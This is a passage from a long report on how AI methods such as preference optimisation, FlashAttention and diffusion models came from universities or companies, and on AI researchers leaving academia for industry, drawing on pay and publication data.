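The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. The formula contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Training adjusts π to make the choices people made as probable as possible, so the language model serves as its own reward model.

Suppose β is 0.5. At the start of training, π equals π₀, so the formula gives each answer a one-half probability of being preferred. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the expression inside σ becomes 0.5 × (log 2 − log ½) = 0.69. The predicted probability that people favor the preferred answer then rises to two thirds.

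Direct preference optimisation needs two networks instead of four. For a model with 6 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, this cuts the memory for the parameters from 48 gigabytes to 24. Training needs more memory on top of this, but less than before because only one network is learning. The method generates no new answers during training, so a university group can start with an existing set of preferences that it downloads. It also needs fewer trial runs to find settings that work. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes it as simpler to implement and more stable.

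In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimisation matched or beat the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, at summarising and at answering in conversation. Those models were small even in 2023, but companies soon adopted the new method, and Meta used it to train Llama 3.

### Making better use of each chip

Stanford researchers also led the work on FlashAttention, which speeds up attention without changing its results. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) noticed that chips computing attention spent most of their time moving numbers rather than calculating. An Nvidia A100 reads its main memory at 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second, and its much smaller on-chip memory at about 19. Standard attention writes a score for every pair of tokens to the slower main memory, so a text twice as long needs four times the space.

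FlashAttention instead works through the scores in blocks that fit on the chip, and never stores the whole table. Softmax needs a total over all the scores, so the program keeps a running total and the largest score so far, and rescales its earlier results when a new block changes them. It also recalculates some numbers during backpropagation rather than storing them. In a test on GPT-2, FlashAttention raised the arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts the usual speed-up at two to three times.

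PagedAttention saves memory when a model answers users. To avoid repeating work, the model stores the keys and values of all the tokens so far. For a model with 13 billion parameters, that takes about 800 kilobytes per token, or 1.6 gigabytes for 2,048 tokens. Earlier software reserved one continuous block of memory for the longest answer a user might get. In *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) found that only 20% to 38% of this memory held anything useful.

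A group based mainly at Berkeley borrowed a way of managing memory from operating systems, which have long divided memory into small pages and handed them out as programs need them. A chip running a language model could then serve two to four times as many requests in the same time. The group released the method in a free program called vLLM.

### Reasoning by reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

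DeepSeek's model wrote 16 answers to each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, and a program checked them. The training algorithm compared each answer's reward, rᵢ, with those of the other 15:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answers +1.7 and the wrong ones −0.6, and training makes the right ones more likely. On a difficult American school mathematics contest, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

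Inventing the algorithm took little computing power. DeepSeek had introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), using a model with 7 billion parameters. It removed the need for a value model, much as direct preference optimisation had removed the need for a reward model. Using it at full scale took far more computing power, because the run generated 512 answers in each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, and each could be tens of thousands of tokens long.

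### Who invented what

The table gives the employers of the inventors at the time.

| Part | Year | Inventors | Employers | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2014 | Bahdanau and colleagues | Jacobs University Bremen, University of Montreal | University |
| Subword tokens | 2015 | Sennrich and colleagues | University of Edinburgh, in cooperation with Samsung | University |
| Residual connections | 2015 | He and colleagues | Microsoft | Company |
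| Transformer | 2017 | Vaswani and colleagues | Google, including a University of Toronto student working there | Company |
| Learning from human preferences | 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | OpenAI, DeepMind | Company |
| Generative pre-training | 2018 | Radford and colleagues | OpenAI | Company |
| Scaling laws | 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues | OpenAI, Johns Hopkins University | Mixed |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | Hoffmann and colleagues | DeepMind | Company |
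| FlashAttention | 2022 | Dao and colleagues | Stanford, University at Buffalo | University |
| Direct preference optimisation | 2023 | Rafailov and colleagues | Stanford; one also at CZ Biohub, a non-profit institute | University |
| PagedAttention | 2023 | Kwon and colleagues | Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego; one independent | University |
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | 2024–25 | Teams at OpenAI and DeepSeek | OpenAI, DeepSeek | Company |

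Someone else might choose a different twelve. Barnett's list is less open to that objection, because it covers the pre-training methods that the developers of two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, reported using. It contains 36 innovations, of which Barnett labels 29 as industry and seven as academic. Sorting them by the compute used in the original experiments shows where universities drop out:

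| Operations used | Innovations | Academic |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 | 1 |
| Below 10²¹ | 9 | 5 |
| 10²¹ to 10²² | 6 | 0 |
| Above 10²² | 12 | 1 |

Universities produced more than half of the innovations that needed some compute but less than 10²¹ operations, and only one of the 18 that needed more. The innovations that needed negligible compute seem not to fit this pattern because most of them are ways to spread training over many chips. Testing these methods takes little time but a lot of hardware, in one case the equivalent of about 480 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

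The two expensive academic innovations show how universities can get around the problem of cost. A large consortium that included Apple and Toyota's research institute developed a way of finishing training on especially good data. Three Berkeley researchers developed a method for splitting very long texts between chips, and tested it on hardware equivalent to about 400 H100s.

Access to compute cannot explain why companies also did so well with ideas that needed few resources. Noam Shazeer of Google, one of the inventors of the Transformer, was the sole author of another such innovation on Barnett's list, an improvement to the layers between the attention steps. Learning from preferences also needed few resources, since each experiment with human feedback took at most five hours of people's time. Companies had hired many of the best researchers and, in those years, gave some of them considerable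 freedom.

Universities may be running out of cheap experiments. Barnett found that the compute behind a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold, so the cost of that compute nearly doubled each year. Still, about half of the innovations on the list would have been possible with eight H100 GPUs, which a well-funded university group can rent.

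Barnett's figures are rough. They leave out failed experiments, and developers tend to cite their own colleagues. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3. The labels also hide some teams that mixed university and industry researchers. A method for running models with 8-bit numbers counts as industry work, although its first author was a PhD student at the University of Washington.

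### What companies have not published

Since about 2023, any such count has left out an unknown number of company inventions. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, data or training method, and DeepMind has since begun to delay papers it considers strategic. Barnett could study only open-weight models because companies withhold such details.

The table probably overstates how much universities have contributed in recent years. They produced three of its five newest parts, but they publish nearly everything they find. If a company had discovered something like FlashAttention a year earlier and kept it secret, Stanford would still get the credit.

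### University work in 2025 and 2026

Apart from building fully open models, universities have recently done much of their most useful work on these parts by explaining why they work or fail. Kaplan's team measured its scaling laws but could not derive them. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used two properties of the text to predict how quickly a model's loss falls with more data. One is how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. The other is how fast the next token becomes easier to predict given more of the preceding text. The predictions closely matched experiments on two small collections of text, with no numbers adjusted to fit. If they also hold for much larger models, developers could plan training with fewer test runs.

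*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026), from Concordia University in Montreal, derives similar laws for a toy model that predicts each token only from the one before. They attribute this to a few words being very common and most being rare, so that a larger model improves by representing more of the rare ones.

Developers save time and memory by storing numbers with fewer digits, but training with FlashAttention then sometimes collapses. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025), researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing traced this to rounding errors that added up because they tended to go in the same direction. They prevented the collapse with a small change to the calculation.

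*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), from a group at Carnegie Mellon University, examines whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only brings out what it learned in pre-training. The group trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning added new abilities only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the problems were just beyond what the model could already do reliably. Such a clean test is hard to run on a company's largest models, because their training data may already contain something close to almost any test problem.

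## Image generators: a university invention that companies scaled up

Most well-known programs that turn a written description into a picture use diffusion models, a method that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published in 2015. Few people used it for the next five years. In 2020 a Berkeley group made it produce convincing images, and by 2022 OpenAI and Google had scaled it up. Stable Diffusion, the version anyone could download, combined a method developed at a German university with a non-profit's data and a start-up's computers.

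### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to create images by learning to remove noise from them. Training starts with a real image, x₀, and random noise of the same size, ε, and mixes the two:

xₜ = √aₜ x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) ε

As the step number, t, rises from 1 to 1,000, aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. The schedule in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) leaves 72% of each pixel's original value after 250 steps, 28% after 500 and 0.6% after 1,000.

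A neural network receives the noisy image and the step number, and guesses the noise. Training adjusts its weights to make the average squared error as small as possible:

L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

Here ε̂ is the network's guess, and the average covers many images, steps and samples of noise.

To create a new image, the program starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise, and the program removes a small part of it and adds a little fresh noise. The program runs these steps 1,000 times. Large shapes appear first and details last.

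The steps have to be small because a slightly wrong guess causes a large error while the image is still mostly noise. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the noise added to it is −1. After 500 steps, the pixel has a value of −0.82. If the network guesses that the noise is −0.9 and the program removes it all at once, the pixel comes out as 0.16 instead of 0.5. With small steps, the network can correct its guess as the image becomes clearer.

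### From Stanford to Berkeley

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, took the idea from the physics of processes such as ink spreading through water. If such a process is divided into small enough steps, each step has a simple reverse. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, tree bark and CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, and released their code. The US Office of Naval Research and Khan Academy, a non-profit online school, funded Sohl-Dickstein.

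The images looked poor. In Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023), Sohl-Dickstein recalled thinking, "I think that colored blob looks like a truck." Most researchers were more interested in a University of Montreal method that Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network makes images while another tries to tell them from real ones. GANs produced sharper images in a single pass, but they were hard to train. For example, a GAN trained on many animals might end up drawing only dogs.

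In 2019 Yang Song, a doctoral student at Stanford, and his adviser Stefano Ermon developed a very similar method, starting from a different idea. Their network learned which small changes to an image's pixels would make it more probable. These changes are given by the slope of the log probability, ∇ log p(x), known as the score. A network cannot learn the score where there are no training images, so they added noise to spread the images out (Song and Ermon, 2019, *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*). They trained one network on many noise levels, then generated images by following the slope while gradually reducing the noise level. Song did not know about the 2015 paper until Sohl-Dickstein emailed him.

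Jonathan Ho, who had recently finished his PhD at Berkeley, combined the two lines of work. When a noisy image comes from a known original, its score is −ε/√(1 − aₜ), where ε is the added noise, so a network that predicts the noise is also estimating the score. Ho and his co-authors used this to simplify the training of Sohl-Dickstein's model, and they also gave the model a better network.

The Berkeley researchers measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower score means the two are more alike. On CIFAR-10, Song and Ermon's model had scored 25.3. The Berkeley model scored 3.17, better than most GANs. On larger pictures of bedrooms it scored 4.9, still behind the 2.65 of Nvidia's StyleGAN. It was also slow, taking five minutes to generate 128 of the larger images. Public grants supported the work, and Google provided the chips through a programme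 for outside researchers.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI showed in 2021 that larger diffusion models could beat the best GANs on ImageNet. Ho moved to Google, where he and Tim Salimans developed a way to make images follow a description more closely. The network guesses the noise twice, with and without the description, and the program exaggerates the difference:

guess used = guess without + s × (guess with − guess without)

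If the description changes the guess for a pixel from 0.2 to 0.3 and s is 3, the program uses 0.5. A higher s gives images that fit the text better but vary less.

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April 2022, and Google announced Imagen a month later. Both systems combined diffusion with a model that had learned to represent text. Neither company released the weights.

### Latent diffusion

Early diffusion models ran every step on every pixel. This was wasteful because, as Ho and colleagues had found, more than half of the information needed to store an exact copy of a CIFAR-10 image describes details that people cannot see. Four researchers from universities in Munich and Heidelberg, with Patrick Esser of the video software company Runway, avoided much of the waste by compressing the images first.

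In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues trained one network to compress images and another to restore them. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. Shrinking each side by a factor of eight and keeping four numbers for each position leaves 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 numbers, or 48 times fewer. The diffusion model adds and removes noise only in this compressed version, called the latent. The restoring network then produces the full image in one pass. Developers can train the compression once and reuse it for many diffusion models.

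To find the best amount of compression, the team trained models on the same type of chip with the same number of steps and about the same number of parameters. Models with little or no compression learned slowly, while those that shrank each side of the image by a factor of 32 lost too much detail. After two million steps, the model that shrank each side by a factor of eight had an FID 38 points lower than the one without compression. In a separate test on filling in missing parts of photographs, compression made the models at least 2.7 times faster and improved the images.

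Training OpenAI's most powerful models had taken the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on one Nvidia V100 chip. The German team trained most of its models on a single, newer A100. The German Research Foundation and a federal project on safe AI for self-driving cars funded the team.

The team's text-to-image model reached an FID of 12.6 (lower is better), almost matching the 12.2 of OpenAI's GLIDE, which had about four times as many parameters. Without Ho and Salimans's guidance method, the team's model scored 23.3, so the university group depended on an idea that Google had let its researchers publish.

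### Stable Diffusion

The model needed a huge number of captioned images, which LAION, a German non-profit, had collected from the web. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes its largest collection, with 5.85 billion image-text pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. ImageNet had relied on paid labellers, but LAION used text that was already attached to images online. It removed poor matches with CLIP, an OpenAI model that estimates how well a text fits an image. OpenAI had released CLIP's weights but not the images it was trained on. Stable Diffusion also used part of CLIP to interpret users' descriptions.

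Stability AI, a start-up in London, donated the compute. Training took 150,000 hours on A100 chips, or about 24 days on 256 chips, according to the model card, a technical description published with Stable Diffusion. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, put the market price at $600,000, or $4 per chip-hour. A large research grant could have covered this, but the group would have had to win the grant before it could show that such a model would work.

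The developers released the weights in August 2022, four months after OpenAI announced DALL·E 2. People could run the model on a good home graphics card, and researchers could modify it. In 2023, for example, Lvmin Zhang and Maneesh Agrawala at Stanford published ControlNet, which lets users control a picture's composition with a sketch or a human pose.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the collection and released a cleaned version the following year. Outsiders could find these images because the list of links was public, but they cannot check most companies' training data this way.

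### Since 2022

Most of the inventors moved to companies. Sohl-Dickstein went to Google and Song to OpenAI, while Ho left Google for a start-up. In 2024, Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Esser founded Black Forest Labs, which sells image models and releases the weights of some of them. Björn Ommer, who had led the German group, stayed at the university in Munich.

Ermon remains a professor at Stanford and runs Inception, according to notes on a podcast, *Stefano Ermon on Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The company applies diffusion to text, refining many words at once rather than writing them one at a time. On The TWIML AI Podcast, Ermon described Inception's Mercury 2 as the first commercial-scale diffusion language model that can reason, and argued that such models are faster and cheaper to run.

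Video generators followed a similar path from universities to companies. In 2022 William Peebles of Berkeley and Saining Xie of New York University replaced the usual convolutional network in a diffusion model with a Transformer. Peebles then joined OpenAI and helped lead development of Sora, a video generator that also uses a diffusion model with a Transformer. OpenAI presented Sora in 2024.

Diffusion is still central to the field. In a talk, Sander Dieleman of Google DeepMind explained how to build image and video generators by compressing the data and then learning to remove noise (AI Engineer, *Building Image and Video Generators from Latents to Control*, 2026). *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists other uses, including weather forecasting and the design of proteins and materials. AlphaFold 3 also uses diffusion to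 place atoms.

But diffusion competes with autoregressive generation, which builds up an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. OpenAI described the image generator it added to ChatGPT in 2025 as autoregressive. People now create four billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

### Why did it take five years?

Too little compute, too little attention or missing ideas could each explain the delay from 2015 to 2020. These explanations have different implications for whether the division between universities and companies slowed progress.

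If compute was the obstacle, universities held the idea back because they lacked machines, and a company or a public computing centre could have developed it sooner. The training costs do not support this for the years before 2020:

| Model | Year | Developer | Training time in chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First high-quality model, tiny images | 2020 | Berkeley | 3.5 |
| Largest models without compression | 2021 | OpenAI | 150 to 1,000 |
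| Stable Diffusion | 2022 | Munich group, Runway, Stability AI | 6,250 |

The Berkeley group trained its CIFAR-10 model in 10.6 hours on hardware similar to eight V100s. Chips ten times slower would have taken less than five days. The figure leaves out unsuccessful experiments, but many university groups could have done several such runs in 2015. Sohl-Dickstein had moved to Google Brain by March 2017, according to slides from a talk (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*). Google had plenty of chips, yet the breakthrough came from Berkeley three years later. Compute became an obstacle only afterwards, when developers wanted large images that matched a text.

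Lack of attention explains more. "I don't think at the time this was seen as exciting," Sohl-Dickstein told Quanta Magazine. Some specialists did notice the paper. Huszar (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning by Inverting Diffusion Processes*, called it one of his favourites at that year's main machine learning conference. But GANs gave better pictures, so academics and companies had good reason to work on them instead. Song had to rediscover much of the method at the university where Sohl-Dickstein had developed it, even though the result and its code had been published.

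This explanation gives some support to Aghion and his co-authors' argument that academic freedom produces more variety. Ho chose generative modelling partly because he found it "the most mathematically beautiful subdiscipline of machine learning", and a manager might well have told him to improve a GAN instead. But no other academic with the same freedom had made the method work in the previous five years.

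The Berkeley group's tests are the best evidence that ideas were missing. With the same network, the older training objective gave an FID of 13.5 on CIFAR-10, and the simplified one gave 3.17. Some of the mathematics behind this change dated from 2011, but no one had shown how well it worked across many noise levels until Song and Ermon did, less than a year before Ho's paper.

The network also needed newer parts. Its basic shape, the U-Net, came from the University of Freiburg in 2015. In early 2017 OpenAI published the version that Ho's group later adapted, and the group took another component from Google's Transformer paper of that June. Most of what the network needed was available by mid-2017, so greater interest from researchers might have saved up to three of the five years. It might have saved more if a simpler network would have worked almost as well.

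If missing ideas caused most of the delay, dividing the research between universities and companies did little harm in this case, because each published what the other needed. OpenAI and Google then scaled up the Berkeley method in less than two years. The same exchange would be harder today, because a company that improved its image network might not publish the design.

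## Professors and graduates who move to industry

Most of the people who invented diffusion models ended up at companies, and many other AI researchers have done the same. By 2019, 68% of AI researchers in the United States worked outside universities, up from 48% in 2001. American job records show that people who move to industry earn much more, publish far less and get more patents. The records end in 2021, and companies have since begun to hire economists, mathematicians and philosophers as well as computer scientists.

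### The Census study

A study based only on papers loses track of researchers who stop publishing when they move to industry. Akcigit and colleagues avoided this problem by linking a large publication database to US Census Bureau records of where people work and what they earn. They matched 63% of the authors listed on papers, using name, location and employer. They counted people as AI researchers if they had published most often in AI or a closely related field, which gave a sample of 42,000.

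Their categories are broad. "Industry" means every employer except universities and colleges, so it includes hospitals, where many of the older researchers who leave universities go. Anyone who has written a paper counts as a researcher, so many of the people who "leave academia" are PhD students taking their first full-time job rather than professors giving up a post.

| Measure | 2001 or earlier | 2019 to 2021 |
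|---|---|---|
| Industry's share of AI researchers | 48% | 68% |
| Industry's share of AI papers | 27% | 32% |
| Industry's share of AI patents | 86% | 95% |
| Pay at the top 1%, industry | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Pay at the top 1%, universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |

The number of researchers at companies grew much faster than the number of papers they published. In 2001 the average university researcher wrote about 2.5 times as many papers as the average industry researcher, and by 2019 about 4.5 times as many.

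Around 2010, about 2.2% of academic AI researchers left for industry each year. By the early 2020s, 3.4% did. Among those under 40, the rate rose from 4.4% to 6.6%. After 2017, the growth in departures among these younger researchers came entirely from moves to firms that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. Akcigit and his co-authors connect this to the Transformer, which gave an advantage to companies that already had a lot of data and computers. But Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018, so part of the change may simply reflect Google being newly counted as an older firm.

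### Pay

The table shows the pay that only 1% of researchers exceed, in 2015 dollars. At this level, the gap between the two sectors grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, a rise of roughly 400%, compared with 75% among scientists in all fields. The true gap in AI is probably larger, because the records leave out unexercised share options and gains on shares that people own.

Most researchers face a much smaller pay gap. From 2011 to 2021, men earned an average of about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 at universities, while women earned $113,000 and $77,000. Low-paid PhD students pull down the university averages.

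Top pay has risen greatly since the records end. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a report that Meta offered $250 million over four years to a researcher who had co-founded a start-up. That is more than 100 times the yearly pay of a top academic in 2021, even after inflation. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, along with part of his start-up's team. Shazeer left Google again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI, two days before John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic (*AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, Axios, 2026). These cases are extreme, and neither offer went to someone leaving a university post, but a young professor deciding whether to stay will have heard of them.

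### What changes after a move

People who leave universities may differ from those who stay, for example by being more ambitious or restless. Akcigit and his co-authors therefore compared people who moved to industry with people who moved between universities. They matched the two groups by age, field and year of moving, and followed both from three years before to three years after the move. They calculated the effect of moving to industry as the change in the first group minus the change in the second.

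People who moved to industry wrote about 65% fewer papers than expected from the comparison group, but they had 530% more patents and earned 63% more. These percentages are converted from logarithmic effects of −1.04 for papers, 1.84 for patents and 0.49 for pay.

The patent figure makes the change look larger than it is, because few academics patent anything. The chance of obtaining a patent in a given year rose by six percentage points, while the chance of publishing any paper fell by 30 points.

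The people who moved to companies and those who moved to other universities were on similar paths beforehand, which makes the comparison more convincing. But some people choose a company because they are tired of writing papers, and they might have published less wherever they worked. New PhDs who join companies are also being compared with people who need papers to win a permanent university job. Working at a company probably explains most of the fall in publishing, but perhaps not all of it.

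Moving to industry raised pay by only 23% for scientists across all fields, compared with 63% in AI. Scott Stern's study of biologists found that jobs that let people pursue their own research pay 20% to 30% less, which means jobs without that freedom pay 25% to 43% more. The raise across all fields is close to this range, but the raise in AI is well above it. AI companies therefore seem to be paying for scarce skills as well as for the freedom that researchers give up.

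All these moves happened between 2004 and 2018, when Google and Facebook let their researchers publish quite freely. Because DeepMind and OpenAI have become more secretive, someone who moves today may well publish even less.

Besides publishing fewer papers, scholars who move to industry seem to produce less novel work. Akcigit and his co-authors cite this finding from *Private Sector Is Hoarding AI Researchers* (2025), by Roman Jurowetzki, Daniel Hain and colleagues. The study followed researchers across millions of papers, according to the newsletter rokosbas' *The Antibiotic Warning*. An earlier version, from 2021, found that highly cited researchers and deep learning specialists were the most likely to leave. Their citations rose at first, then declined the longer they stayed in industry.

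This could mean that companies steer people towards safer problems, as the model of Aghion and his co-authors predicts. It could also mean that companies leave their employees' most original work unpublished because it is the most valuable. These two explanations are not easy to separate by studying published papers. In either case, other researchers see less new work from the people who moved.

### New PhDs, and the students left behind

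In 2011, new AI PhDs split almost evenly, with 40.9% going to industry and 41.6% to academic jobs. By 2022, academic careers had become the exception, with 70.7% going to industry and 20% to academia. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, takes these figures from Stanford's AI Index, and most writers still quote the 2022 figure. Because the number of PhDs also changed, academia's smaller share does not mean that universities hired half as many people.

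Some students now leave before they finish. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Naomi Saphra, an incoming assistant professor at Boston University, planned to judge applicants on how likely they were to stay in the programme, as well as how good they were.

When a professor leaves, the students who remain may learn less. The best-known evidence is Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin's *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), which covers 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. After these departures, students from the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them.

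It is harder to show that the departures caused this. A university in decline might lose professors and also attract weaker students. During a boom, local technology companies could hire away both the professors and the students who would have started businesses. Gofman and Jin tested for such changes in universities and cities, and concluded that they were unlikely to explain the results. They found clear effects when the professor had tenure, worked at a top university or specialised in deep learning. They think the most likely reason for the effects is that future founders learned less about AI.

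Their explanation is plausible, because few people could teach deep learning well in those years. The effect may be smaller now that students can learn the basics from free courses and public code. But companies also keep more of their best methods secret, so students have fewer ways to learn them outside a company. Start-ups are also only one measure of what students do, and some of the 62 professors who founded companies will have created jobs for their former students.

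### The departures of 2026

Companies have hired AI professors for about 15 years, but Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says departures rose sharply in 2026. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (张) summarises a July report by The Information that named several computer scientists who had left. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, Washington Post, 2026) describes how companies also recruit from philosophy, economics and public policy departments. The table lists eight of the best-known cases.

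| Researcher | University and field | New employer | University status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelani Nelson | Berkeley, computer science | Anthropic | On leave |
| Rahul Jain | Southern California, reinforcement learning | Google DeepMind | On leave |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Stanford, computer science | Meta | Unclear |
| Bo Li | Illinois, computer science | Meta | Unclear |
| Chad Jones | Stanford, economics | Anthropic | On leave |
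| Anton Korinek | Virginia, economics | Anthropic | On leave |
| Alexander Imas | Chicago, economics | Google | On leave |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Toronto, mathematics | OpenAI | On leave |

Tsimerman, who will work on safety, announced his move minutes after receiving the most prestigious award in mathematics. Nelson joined Anthropic's pre-training team just after stepping down as head of Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer science. ktwu01 points out in *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab？* that Nelson took what Berkeley calls an industrial leave. Some news reports make such moves sound like resignations, and ktwu01 argues that counting leaves as resignations makes the migration look more permanent than it is.

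At least six of these eight professors kept their university posts. The proportion may differ among less famous professors, whose moves seldom make the news. According to 爱范儿, *The Atlantic* made a rough count and found more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. They are few compared with all the professors who work on AI, but they include some of the most prominent. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor at Arizona State University, joked that "I'm joining Anthropic" had become a meme among academics.

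Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, says she worries about losing faculty to AI companies. In The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026), she lists computing power, data and the prospect of valuable shares as the attractions. Two of her professors, Jones and Andrew Hall, are away this academic year.

A professor can also hold a university post and a company job at once, as some at DeepMind did. Fortune (2025) found professors divided over whether this has become rarer since ChatGPT was released. Some saw no change, while Bari, of New York University, thought competition for talent had made it rarer. The Census study found that the share of academic AI researchers with a second job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, though these figures miss most consulting work. Companies may since have begun to demand more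 of people's time, but no comparable count covers the years after 2021.

### What researchers gain

Many researchers move because universities lack the resources for the work they want to do. When Anca Dragan of Berkeley joined DeepMind, she said that safety research on the most advanced models required data, computing power and a budget that she lacked. Researchers inside a company can also sometimes change how it trains its largest model, which outsiders can seldom do.

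The gap in tools is also growing. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026), Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas write that company researchers use models months ahead of what the public can get. OpenAI says that AI agents there do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. If that is roughly right, a good researcher could get much more done there than at a university.

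The public can benefit when researchers move to industry, because a method that an academic might have published and left for others to develop can reach a product within months. High pay also attracts students to AI, including many who would otherwise have gone into finance or other kinds of software. The number of AI researchers in American industry rose from about 7,500 in the decade ending in 2010 to 18,000 in the decade ending in 2021. Universities trained most of these people, so much of the growth came from a larger supply of graduates rather than from professors leaving their posts.

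The direct loss of papers is also modest. If 3.4% of academic researchers leave in a year and each then writes 65% fewer papers, the total falls by about 2%, assuming those who leave had published as much as their colleagues. New researchers can easily make up the difference. But companies mainly want the best researchers, whose teaching and judgement are much harder to replace.

The departures may harm open models more than the number of papers suggests, because few academics have the experience to build them. Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, warned that the departures weaken Western countries' ability to compete with China in open models. Koyejo had supervised a PhD student who developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, and Jain had worked on reinforcement learning for small ones. It is unclear how much of this work will continue without them.

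### Will people on leave return?

A professor who returns from industry can bring back knowledge that companies do not publish. Gonzalez describes this as a healthy cycle, in which academics go to industry, learn how the largest systems work and then teach their students. Fei-Fei Li, who built ImageNet, for example, took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google's cloud business. She returned in 2018 and then helped found the institute that publishes the AI Index.

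Gonzalez doubts that many of his colleagues will follow her. He expects most of those on leave at AI companies to stay there. He thinks someone who has used a company's resources would find it very hard to return to a university and work with graduate students who have little equipment.

Earlier moves to industry give his view some support. In the Census study, about 70% of those who moved were still in industry five years later. That group includes PhD graduates and people who had resigned, neither of whom had a post to return to, so professors on leave might return more often. But the differences in pay and computing power between companies and universities have grown since then, which would keep more of them at companies. Universities commonly limit such leaves to a year or two, so many of the professors who left in 2026 will probably have to decide by 2028 whether to return.

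Even a temporary absence makes more work for colleagues, who have to take over the professor's courses and students because the department usually cannot give the post to someone else. Gonzalez thinks the indirect effects are far more serious than most people realise. A department may be worse off if a professor resigns after two years of uncertainty than if they resign at the start.

### Independent experts

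A computer scientist who joins a company mainly helps improve its models. Hiring economists to study how AI affects jobs raises a different problem, because governments may ask them for advice about their employer's products.

Jones, Korinek and Imas had all published research on the possible economic benefits of very advanced AI before they were hired, so their views predate their new salaries. Some people in Washington still worry that the new recruits will be less free to speak. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's effects on workers, told Tiku that there "isn't an endless bench of experts" who understand the technology and have the public's trust. She still expects the recruits to push their employers to release more data, and notes that Anthropic has published data on how people use Claude, its AI model.

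Brad Carson, a former university president, compared academics' moves to industry to working on climate change for the oil company Exxon. He says former academics have sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He did not name the companies, so nobody can check how common this is. Carson also leads a political fundraising group that Anthropic backs, though this tie to the industry gives him little reason to make the complaint.

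Selective publication can mislead readers even when every published study is honest. Suppose a company's economists finish ten careful studies, five with good news about jobs and five with bad news. If the company publishes the five favourable studies and only one of the others, readers see six studies, five of them favourable. They cannot correct for the missing four because they do not know they exist. Independent economists may also be biased, but their employers usually cannot stop them from publishing.

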